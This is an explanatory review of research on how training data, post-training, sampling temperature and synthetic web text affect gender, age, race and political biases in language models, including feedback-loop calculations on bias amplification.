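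The experiment shows that a model can learn a community's way of talking about outsiders. It doesn't show why the community talks that way, because Hu and colleagues chose the tweets based on the party of the people who wrote them and had no record of what those people had seen in their feeds. Also, a negative sentence about "them" is not always a stereotype.

### Popular posts and "brain rot"

The next study selected text by how much attention it had received. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, borrowed a popular name for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people. They drew on a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways:

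- **By engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By content.** An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled posts as junk if they contained such things as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasting about a luxurious life. The control posts were those it judged thoughtful or informative. Its labels matched those of human judges 76 percent of the time.

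For each definition of junk, four models were trained further on either 1.22 million tokens of junk or the same amount of control text. All then received the same short post-training, so that any difference between them would reflect the posts they were trained on.

Junk posts chosen by engagement did more damage than those chosen by content. After training on engagement junk, the most sensitive model, Llama 3 8B, answered 57.2 percent of a set of difficult school science questions correctly when told to reason step by step, compared with 72.1 percent after training on control posts. Most of the wrong answers after engagement junk included no reasoning. When posts were chosen by content, the scores were 67.7 percent after junk and 76.6 percent after control posts, and replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed the loss.

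Short posts might teach a model to give short answers regardless of the posts' popularity, so Xing and colleagues tested popularity and length separately. When they selected posts by popularity alone, models trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points lower in science than models trained on posts with no engagement. When they selected by length alone, the gap between short and long posts was 10.0 points. Length had a larger effect than popularity on the ability to find information in long texts, and a much larger effect on safety. On a test of harmful requests, where a higher score means more dangerous answers, training on short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popular posts.

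The popularity condition is the closest available test of whether platform amplification harms models. Engagement ranking promotes posts that attract likes and replies, so training on the most popular posts resembles letting the platform choose the training text. But a post can become popular because its author is famous. A cleaner test would compare posts that an algorithm promoted with equally appealing posts that it did not promote.

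The choice of control also matters. The table compares engagement posts that are short and popular with controls that are long and ignored, but a developer who collected tweets without regard to popularity would get a random sample. Xing and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on random tweets and on ordinary web pages from C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

| Test | Original model | Web pages | Long, ignored tweets | Random tweets | Short, popular tweets |
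|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, step by step (percent correct) | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts (score) | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests (risk score, lower is safer) | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Short, popular tweets lowered scores by 14.9 points on the science questions and 18.7 on long texts, but the gaps shrink to 9.6 and 5.4 points when the comparison is with random tweets. Much of the harm on long texts therefore came from tweets in general. On the science questions, random tweets were no worse than web pages, which suggests that part of the loss there came from the extra training itself.

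The study also gave the models a personality questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts, so about half of the increase had nothing to do with popularity or shortness. In another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the score was 0.3 after control posts and 1.1 after junk, so the claim that popular posts give models dark personalities rests largely on Llama.

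None of these tests measured stereotypes or political views. The popular posts were somewhat angrier and clearly more negative than the control posts, so they might well have affected how the models wrote about groups, but Xing and colleagues did not check. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about using popularity as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did when it selected web pages by their score on Reddit. A joke on Twitter may get thousands more likes than a Reddit link to a careful newspaper article, which may get three.

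### Tracing a finished model to its corpus

Experiments that train a model further can show cause and effect, but the models in these experiments had already learned from billions or trillions of other tokens. Researchers can also compare a finished model with the corpus it was trained on. This requires a developer to publish both, as the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, did with its OLMo models and their corpus, Dolma.

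Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied gender and occupation in the Dolma dataset and OLMo models. They took up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted words such as "she" and "him" in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million texts about people in these jobs.

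The base model, which had only been through pretraining, followed the corpus closely. Occupations that appeared with few female words in Dolma also had few women in the output. On average, the share of women was 8.5 percentage points lower in the output than in the corpus.

This gap is hard to interpret because Thaler and colleagues counted words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarded any text that mentioned both sexes. Suppose each text about plumbers contained two pronouns, and each pronoun was male 70 percent of the time, independently of the other. Then 49 percent of texts would be all male and 9 percent all female, so men would make up 84 percent of the remaining texts. The real distortion is smaller, because pronouns in a text about one worker usually refer to the same person, but it could still account for part of the gap.

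Post-training reversed the shortage of women. The share of women was 10.5 percentage points higher than in Dolma in a version trained further on examples of good answers, and 27.1 points higher in a version also trained on choices between better and worse answers. Some of this change may come from the prompts, since the base model completed phrases like "The plumber works" while the post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person.

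The final stage of training may have pushed the last version towards women even though the data used in that stage mentioned men more often. This kind of training pushes a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. Both sets of answers mentioned men more than women, but the imbalance was greater in the rejected set, so moving away from it could lead the model to mention women more.

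In the same version, women became more common in almost all occupations, but the stereotypes persisted. The share of women rose by 51.8 percentage points in the sciences but by only 10.0 in construction and 7.1 in repair work, and the jobs usually associated with men still had the fewest women.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a similar effect of post-training on political views. When the researchers pushed a base model's internal numbers in a partisan direction, it wrote partisan text, but the same push in the post-trained version produced balanced text. The paper argues that the partisan structure remains after post-training, and reports that the push moved an internal partisanship score equally in both versions. This is weak evidence, because the method's arithmetic guarantees an equal shift. The more informative finding is that post-training broke the link between the internal shift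 and the text.

### Models, corpora and public opinion

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S. et al., 2025) examines whether models' political views are closer to their training data or to the public's views. The researchers used a survey about 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, in which at least 1,500 Americans had answered each question. Eight models each answered every question 30 times. The researchers also searched the training corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

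Only the two OLMo models were definitely trained on one of the corpora in the study, Dolma. Their answers correlated with the positions of documents in Dolma (0.57 and 0.63) but not significantly with the survey answers. A test designed for overlapping correlations confirmed that both models were closer to Dolma than to the public. One would expect this if models learn from the people who write online, whose views differ from those of the population.

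The results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public imitation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic voters, but the difference could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, had no significant correlation with either of the corpora used as proxies for its training data. T0, a model trained mainly on C4, had a significant correlation only with the public as a whole.

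Even in the OLMo result, differences between documents in Dolma account for only about 40 percent of the variation in the model's answers (the square of the 0.63 correlation). With 32 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.36 to 0.80.

A correlation like this also cannot show which text a model learned from. Most of the models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus alike, probably because large web corpora resemble one another. Another difficulty is that a language model, Llama, rated the documents. If Llama tends to interpret ambiguous articles according to its own views, and other models share those views, the corpora will look more like the models than they are.

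If OLMo's answers had shown no correlation with Dolma, that would have cast serious doubt on the claim that models absorb the views in their corpora. But even answers that correlate strongly with a corpus can differ greatly from it in level. For example, OLMo's last version could rank occupations in much the same order as in Dolma while describing far more women in all of them.

### Do the results carry over to large models?

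The strongest evidence of cause comes from small models given a concentrated batch of one kind of text at the end of their training. A large model trained from scratch gets the same text mixed with far more text of other kinds. The 1.22 million tokens of junk in the study by Xing and colleagues would make up about one token in two million of OLMo 7B's training text. Their models were also trained on the junk three times, with no other text in between.

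The size of each adjustment to a model's parameters during training also matters. When Xing and colleagues made each adjustment a tenth as large, the gap on long texts between models trained on junk posts and those trained on control posts fell from 18.7 points to 4.3. Results from further training therefore depend partly on settings the researchers chose, and don't show how much damage the same posts would do in ordinary pretraining.

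Size alone does not seem to protect a model. Llama 3 70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, still lost about 5 points on the science questions after training on engagement junk. Xing and colleagues did not report a control run at that size, but the 8B model lost only 1.3 points on the same test after training on control posts, so the junk probably caused most of the 70B model's loss. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in 13 families, without training them on the partisan tweets. Larger models favoured the in-group no more than smaller ones and were very slightly more hostile to the out-group.

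The example of the hostile and friendly writers suggests that a model trained from the start on everyone's text can learn each community's way of writing as one possibility among many, and use it when a prompt contains the right clues. It also suggests that further training on a single community makes that community's style the default. The experiments by Feng, Hu and their colleagues mostly measured this second effect. Their results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company updates its model with a stream of posts from one platform than when a model is trained on those posts among trillions of other tokens.

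A direct test would train two large models from scratch on corpora that differed only in how much of one community's writing they contained. Researchers have done this with toxic forum text, but only with small models. The companies that train the largest models do not publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot even make the kind of comparison that Thaler and colleagues made with OLMo.

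## Do models exaggerate the stereotypes in their data?

Many studies conclude that a language model "amplifies" a stereotype, but they use different baselines. Some compare the model's output with its training data, some with the real population, and some with what people believe. Only the comparison with the training data measures bias amplification.

About 23 percent of American chefs are women. Suppose that women make up 10 percent of the chefs in a model's training text and 15 percent of the chefs in its stories, and that the public guesses the real figure is 30 percent. The share of women in the stories is lower than both the real figure and the public's guess, but higher than in the training text, so the model has weakened the stereotype in its data. A researcher who compared the stories only with employment figures would wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the stereotype,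 when the shortfall came from the training text.

The comparison with real chefs matters most for readers, who may form their idea of chefs from the stories. But that comparison can't show whether an error began with the model or with its training data, and most developers keep their data secret. The few researchers who could check found amplification, though in the most careful study most of it came from the initial method of measurement.

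### How 70 percent can become 100 percent

Pretraining pushes a model to match its training text, as in the earlier example of nurses, so any exaggeration has to come from somewhere else. One possible source is temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

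The temperature setting can make a model choose its most likely word more often without changing what the model has learned. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 70 percent and "he" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, these numbers stay the same. At 0.5, the program squares them, which gives 0.49 and 0.09, so the share of "she" becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "she" approaches 100 percent.

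A low temperature suits questions with one right answer, because unlikely words are often mistakes. In a story about a nurse, however, "he" is unlikely but not a mistake.

Lowering the temperature can reverse a majority as well as exaggerate it, because the most likely word may belong to the smaller group. Suppose a model starts a story by choosing a name, and gives six women's names a probability of 10 percent each and one man's name 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, 60 percent of the stories are about women. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the women's names have a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the man's name has 0.16. About 73 percent of the stories are then about men.

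Thaler and colleagues generated text from OLMo at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, and with two methods that discard unlikely words. The sampling method and the type of prompt together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the share of women. They could still have shifted that share by several percentage points, because occupations differ so much from one another that a shift of that size could explain very little of the variation.

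Post-training can narrow a model's output too. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who rate answers tend to prefer those that already have a high probability under an untuned model, even over equally correct alternatives. Training on their ratings then rewards answers for being typical. If this training squared the probability of each word in the example, "she" would again rise from 70 to 84 percent. Setting the temperature to 1 would not undo this, because the model's own probabilities would have changed.

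Such narrowing is common but not inevitable. The same paper reports that some models produce text that is more varied than the data they should match. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3, a newer family of open models, and found that the same training method affected variety differently depending on the data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that stories about workers became more varied after post-training. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, variety increased more in stories about men than in stories about women.

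### The first measurement

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure bias amplification, in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using programs that label photographs. In one collection of training photographs, women were 67 percent of the people cooking. A program trained on that collection identified 84 percent of the cooks in new photographs as women.

The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70 percent of the people in the training photographs were the same gender. But the bias grew in only about 46 percent of the activities, so the cooking example is more extreme than most.

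The comparison was fair because the new photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. The program probably exaggerated the imbalance because it always chose the likeliest answer, as a language model does when it chooses words at a temperature of zero. If it can't tell whether a blurred figure at a stove is a man or a woman, "woman" is the better guess, so it guesses "woman" every time. This can make the program as accurate as possible on each photograph while still getting the overall proportions wrong.

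### Captions that mention women

Image generators have no correct label to guess, so they could in principle reproduce the proportions in their data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts, does this. They could check because its training data, a huge collection of captioned web images, is public.

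For each of 62 occupations, researchers generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of a mechanic at work". They compared these with 500 training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. On average, the share of women was 12.6 percentage points further from an even split in the generated pictures than in the training images.

Much of this difference came from the captions. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics mentioned the person's gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics, presumably because people comment on what they find unusual. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the data are women. The captions that do not mention gender then cover about 6 women and 56 men, so about 10 percent of them describe women. The prompts did not mention gender either. A model that copied its data perfectly would therefore show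 women in about 10 percent of its images, and would appear to have halved their share.

When Seshadri and colleagues used only training images whose captions did not mention gender, the average amplification fell to 8.7 points. It fell to 4.4 when they also picked captions worded like their prompts, and to 0.7 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The 0.7 figure understates the amplification, because a caption that mentions a woman already specifies the gender to draw. When the caption prompts did not mention gender, the amplification was 2.1 points.

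Most of the apparent amplification thus came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. But users often write short prompts that do not mention gender, so their pictures will still be more stereotyped than the training collection as a whole, even if the model itself adds almost no stereotyping.

The same problem probably affects studies of text. In the sample of training text that Thaler and colleagues examined, occupations were on average 25 percentage points away from an even gender split, compared with 35 points in the output of the base OLMo model. But some of the sentences about female plumbers were written because the plumber was a woman, while a prompt such as "The plumber works" resembles sentences by writers who had no such reason. If matching removed the same share of the gap as it did for Stable Diffusion, about 3.5 of the 10 points would remain. This is only a guess, since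 Thaler and colleagues did not match their prompts to the training text.

### Younger women and older men

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan extended earlier work on gender in image searches to age. They collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men on all five. In IMDb photographs of celebrities whose ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

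The researchers compared the Google images with American census data, which show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but younger in Google Images. The comparison is rough because no census data give both age and gender for individual occupations, so the researchers had to use whole industries. The photographs of celebrities accurately show who becomes famous, but that is a poor guide to the age of working women in general.

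Guilbeault and colleagues examined nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, they measured how strongly 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", were associated with men and with old age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers used the models to measure what online text contains and checked the models' associations against census ages, but they didn't compare each model with its own training data. The result therefore can't show whether GPT-2 exaggerated the link between women and youth or copied it.

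The third part was an experiment with 459 Americans and didn't involve a language model. Participants in one group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before estimating the ages. For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man.

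That figure overstates the effect of the search, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women might have picked a picture to match. Comparison with the control group gives a better estimate. The control group guessed ages about 2.2 years lower for jobs they associated with women, and the gap was 0.8 years wider among people who had seen pictures. This part of the study compares only people's beliefs, so it is evidence about how images affect people, not about whether a model exaggerates its data.

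Finally, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. They chose names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and older men scored highest, although young women scored better than young men. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, so over 30 years he would gain about 1.2 points more than she would. That gap would rarely matter for a single applicant, but it could decide the order of a shortlist of similar applicants.

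Guilbeault and colleagues describe these results as amplification by ChatGPT. They compare its output with the real population, and show that it treats men and women differently in a way that census ages do not justify. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the résumés exaggerate the age gap in that data. The résumés might even understate it, since the gap in the IMDb photographs was four times as large.

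### What models answer and what they write

Comparisons with people's beliefs are less common. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) tested four models with ambiguous sentences about people in different jobs. The models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fit the stereotype for a person's gender. Their choices were closer to people's perceptions than to official job statistics, but more extreme than either.

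More recent models do better when researchers ask them directly. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 roles, including engineer, hairdresser and caring for the elderly. They asked eight models the same questions. The five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of the people surveyed.

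The researchers then asked the models to write scripts and other media about someone in each role, without mentioning gender. On average, the direct answers of the five general-purpose models implied that 44 percent of people in these roles were men, but 66 percent of the characters the models wrote were men. The largest change was for cooks, from 16 to 79 percent. These percentages are approximate, because Kazemi and colleagues had to convert answers such as "most often men" into numbers. The American sample also had only 30 people, though their answers agreed closely with employment statistics.

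The shift towards men depended on language. It was small when the researchers asked in English for stories about Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the problem. The shift was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the stories reflect the media in the models' training data, since about three quarters of characters in film and television are men. This is plausible, because a model that has learned to imitate different kinds of writing would describe cooks differently in a screenplay and in a labour report. But if scripts were the source, the models would have weakened the bias, from about 75 percent men to 66. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training data is scripts, so these figures cannot show whether the models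 strengthened or weakened the bias.

The study's results for UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, support the idea that training data matters. The model wrote about women slightly more often than its direct answers implied. Its developers had trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

Stories written by models also tend to leave out middle-aged people. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories by Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama about everyday subjects such as saving money and making friends. When the prompt did not give an age, the main character's median age was 30, and only 6 percent of the characters were between 40 and 59. When the prompt asked for an older adult, Gemini named the character Arthur in 64 of 66 stories.

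In more than half of the stories about older adults, a younger person helped the main character. But older characters solved their own problems in 46 percent of their stories, compared with 57 percent for younger characters, a difference that could be due to chance. Sojib and colleagues did not compare the stories with the training data, the population or public opinion, and novelists may favour young heroes just as much.

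### More than a million imaginary workers

Arthur is believable as a single character but not when he appears 64 times. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale. It compared official employment statistics with over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium.

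For the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99 percent of workers the same gender, and Gemini 89 percent. Each profile may be reasonable by itself, since a person asked to describe one nurse would probably also describe a woman. But thousands of such profiles together give a badly wrong picture of a profession, and a company that used them to imagine its customers would see no male nurses.

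Temperature alone is unlikely to explain results this uniform. Turning a 75 percent majority into 99 percent would require a temperature of about 0.24, far below the 0.7 that Guilbeault and colleagues give as ChatGPT's default. The probabilities were probably already lopsided, whether because of the training text, the wording of the prompt or post-training. Without the training data, van der Linden and colleagues could not separate these causes.

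Averaged over the occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic. The models left Black workers almost entirely out of many occupations and mostly placed them in a few, such as security guard and bus driver.

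It is harder to say whether the profiles contained too many women or too few. The researchers report that women were slightly over-represented on average, but their main statistical model puts women 6.1 percentage points below their real share in a typical occupation. When the profiles for nearly every occupation are all male or all female, such figures depend heavily on which occupations researchers include and how they weight them.

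### Stereotypes that models weaken or reverse

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one. In 20 of these, the profiles were mostly of women. All four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in reality, and 78 percent of engineers, compared with 15 percent.

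The models also almost eliminated a real pay gap between men and women. In the occupations with enough data, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but three of the four models typically gave men and women identical salaries. A reader of these profiles would think pay is more equal than it is, so a weaker stereotype is not always more accurate.

Post-training is the most likely cause of the shift towards women. Researchers can track its effect in OLMo 3 because the developers have published the model after each stage. Gadhia and colleagues prompted four successive versions to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. After the final stage, the odds that a worker was a woman were 3.1 times as high as in the base model. An increase of that size would raise the share of women to 68 percent in an occupation that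 started at 40 percent, but only to 6 percent in one that started at 2 percent. This helps explain how a model can write about many more women while almost all of its carpenters remain men.

The data used in the first stage of post-training does not explain the increase. Words for women were 7.7 percent more common in it than words for men, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. A model that copied or exaggerated those associations would have written about more men. Post-training can therefore move a stereotype in the opposite direction to the data.

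Reversal can also create new imbalances. In the training text that Thaler and colleagues studied, healthcare support jobs were within 1 percentage point of an even split between women and men, but in the final OLMo version's output they were 37 points away. Averaged over all occupations, that version was as far from an even split as its pretraining data, but it leaned towards women in many jobs where the data leaned towards men.

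A model may still hold a stereotyped association when its answers look balanced. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a pattern in several models' internal numbers that tracks how expert a user seems to be. A user's gender, race and social class affected this pattern even when the models' answers showed no difference between groups. When the researchers altered the pattern directly, the models' answers and hiring decisions changed. An association that ordinary tests miss could therefore still influence decisions in situations those tests do not cover.

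## What happens when models train on text written by models?

A model that slightly exaggerates a stereotype does limited damage by itself. The damage could be greater if people publish its output on the web and the next model trains on it, because that model may exaggerate an association that is already too strong. Whether these small exaggerations add up depends on how much synthetic text enters each new corpus and how far each model's output departs from what the model learned.

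### How much of the web do models write?

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program that looks for wording typical of language models. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35 percent.

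A newer estimate is much higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24 percent of pages in all languages in August 2026, and at 33 percent of English pages. They used Open Pangram and a second detector, and corrected for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag. Missed pages explain only part of the difference from Pew's 10 percent. In one of their tests, Open Pangram caught 72 percent of English texts written entirely by models. But for Pew to arrive at 10 percent if the true share were 33 percent, its detector would have to catch only 28 percent of synthetic pages, assuming it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human pages. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages and set the detector to flag pages more readily. The true share for English is probably somewhere between a tenth and a third.

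Neither of Pew's figures measures the share of synthetic text in a training corpus. The 35 percent figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10 to 15 percent of pages, according to Pew Research Center's notes on its method. It also excludes pages published before ChatGPT's release, though developers can still train on them. The 10 percent figure describes a single raw snapshot and counts every page once, whereas a model learns from tokens, so long pages matter more. Developers can also pool snapshots from many years. If a developer combined equal amounts of text from 2020, when the web contained hardly any synthetic text, and from a snapshot that was 24 percent synthetic, the mixture would be about 12 percent synthetic.

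It is hard to predict whether quality filters will raise or lower the share of synthetic text. Visokay and colleagues found synthetic text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6 percent of pages from the most central ones. A filter that removed pages from obscure sites would lower the share. But half of the examples of good writing used to train the DataComp-LM filter were synthetic, so filters of that kind may favour pages written by models.

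### What synthetic text has done to the web so far

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new material. It sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and estimated that by mid-2025 AI had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published websites. This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but the two studies used detectors from the same company, so they could share errors.

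Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common fears about AI text. They compared each month's share of AI text with a measure of what the pages were like.

| What they measured in each month's pages | Correlation with the share of AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Share of factual claims that were false | −0.19 | No |
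| Links to other sites per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Padding, judged by how far a file compresses | −0.02 | No |
| Similarity in style between pages | 0.24 | No |

The monthly correlations cannot show that AI text caused the changes, because the share of AI text rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose. A direct comparison of AI pages with other pages is more convincing. The AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the other pages.

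The negative results are also weak evidence. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for similarity in style is roughly −0.11 to 0.54, so style may well have become more uniform, as 83 percent of the Americans in an accompanying survey believed.

Dolezal and colleagues did not measure stereotypes. A cheerful page is probably less likely to contain insults about immigrants, but it can still describe nurses as women by default. The greater similarity in meaning is more relevant to stereotypes, since a web full of similar pages could repeat the same few characters, as the worker profiles in the study by van der Linden and colleagues did.

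### Model collapse

Models may degrade when they train on one another's output, a problem widely known as model collapse. The term comes from work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2023 and 2024. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes it as a gradual drift away from the original data, during which rare events disappear.

This can happen even if every model copies its data without exaggeration. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 midwives in a corpus is a man, and that a model writes 1,000 texts about midwives, each with exactly that probability of featuring a man. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If the next model learns only from those texts, it will have no male midwives to copy, and neither will any model after it.

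The other 63 percent of runs will each include at least one man, and 1.6 on average, which keeps the average share across all runs at 1 in 1,000. But any loss is permanent. If such chains continued for long enough, 999 out of 1,000 would end with no male midwives. Real models would lose them more slowly, because they usually give some probability to combinations they have not seen.

The standard reply is that developers can keep the old text. Proskurina and colleagues cite research by Matthias Gerstgrasser and others, which found that keeping enough human data in the training mix can prevent or weaken collapse. Common Crawl still has its pages from before ChatGPT, so a new corpus can include the original text about the male midwife, no matter how many synthetic texts leave him out.

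Keeping human text in the training data protects well against losing rare content by chance. It works less well against a model that consistently exaggerates in one direction, because the synthetic text still shifts the whole corpus in that direction.

### What keeps a loop stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how much training on model outputs can amplify bias. They begin with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which. A program that always gives the likeliest answer labels them all as nurses. If people post those labels online and the next program trains on them, its training data contains too many nurses. A program that labels a random two thirds as nurses mislabels more individual pictures but keeps the proportion unchanged.

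In the general version, people add m new examples in each round and the current model adds k. Developers then train a new model on everything collected so far. Suppose that the rate of some association in a model's output never differs from the rate in its training data by more than δ. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the output then never differs from the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m

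however many rounds take place. If half of the new examples come from people, the limit is 2δ. If a fifth do, it is 5δ.

A loop therefore stays close to the human data if people keep supplying new examples and models reproduce the frequencies they learned. Perfect copying would keep the rate constant even if models supplied most of the new data. Without any new human data, the formula gives no limit.

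### An illustration with invented numbers

A simpler version shows where a loop settles. Suppose that human writers make a nurse a woman at a rate h, that a share a of each new corpus is synthetic, and that every model raises the rate by d above that of its corpus. If the current corpus has a rate of r, the next one will have

(1 − a)h + a(r + d)

The rate stops changing when this equals r. Solving for r gives

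r = h + a·d/(1 − a)

with a maximum of 1. The models' own output settles at a rate d higher than this, which matches the limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved. The table takes h as 0.70.

| Synthetic share (a) | Change per model (d) | Corpus settles at | Model output settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

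With a synthetic share of 35 percent, the rate in the corpus makes most of its rise within two rounds and then hardly changes. With 80 percent, the rate takes longer to level off and rises much further, to 0.74 after one round and about 0.83 after five. If the whole corpus were synthetic, the rate would rise by 0.05 each round and reach 1 after six.

A synthetic share of 35 percent is probably too high for a current corpus, for the reasons given above. An exaggeration of 0.05 equals the average that Zhao and colleagues measured for programs that label photographs. Seshadri and colleagues found an exaggeration of about 0.02 or less for an image generator after they matched prompts to captions. With that exaggeration of 0.02 and the same synthetic share, the corpus would settle at 0.71, a change few readers would notice.

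The negative values matter because post-training can weaken a stereotype, as it did in OLMo's texts about scientists. A feedback loop amplifies the models' changes in either direction. If models that weaken the stereotype wrote much of the web's text about engineers, the share of women among engineers in the corpus would rise with each round until it levelled off.

The most important assumption is that human writing stays the same. If people read synthetic text and start to write like it, h will rise too. If human writers shift half as far from their original rate as the corpus does, the total rise doubles, and the corpus in the first row settles at 0.75 instead of 0.73. Nobody has measured how far people shift.

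The illustration also assumes that a and d stay constant. But the synthetic share of the web is growing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The exaggeration must also shrink as the rate approaches 1, because there is less left to exaggerate. Each model in the illustration trains only on the latest corpus. If developers also kept earlier corpora, the rate would change much more slowly but approach the same level, as long as the synthetic share of new text stayed the same.

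### Loops with photographs and short texts

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on the photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used. They chose activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the people were women. Women made up about 70 percent of the people overall, but the first program labelled 90 percent as women. In each round they added 5,000 images and trained a new program. After 16 rounds, the newest program labelled 97 percent of the people as women when earlier programs had labelled four fifths of the added images, and 95 percent when they had labelled half. For activities with mostly men, the labels shifted further towards men.

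Most of this exaggeration arose before the feedback loop began. The first program, trained entirely on human labels, added 20 percentage points, and 16 rounds of feedback added another 5 to 7. The figure had little room to rise above 90 percent, so the loop might have added more if the initial error had been smaller.

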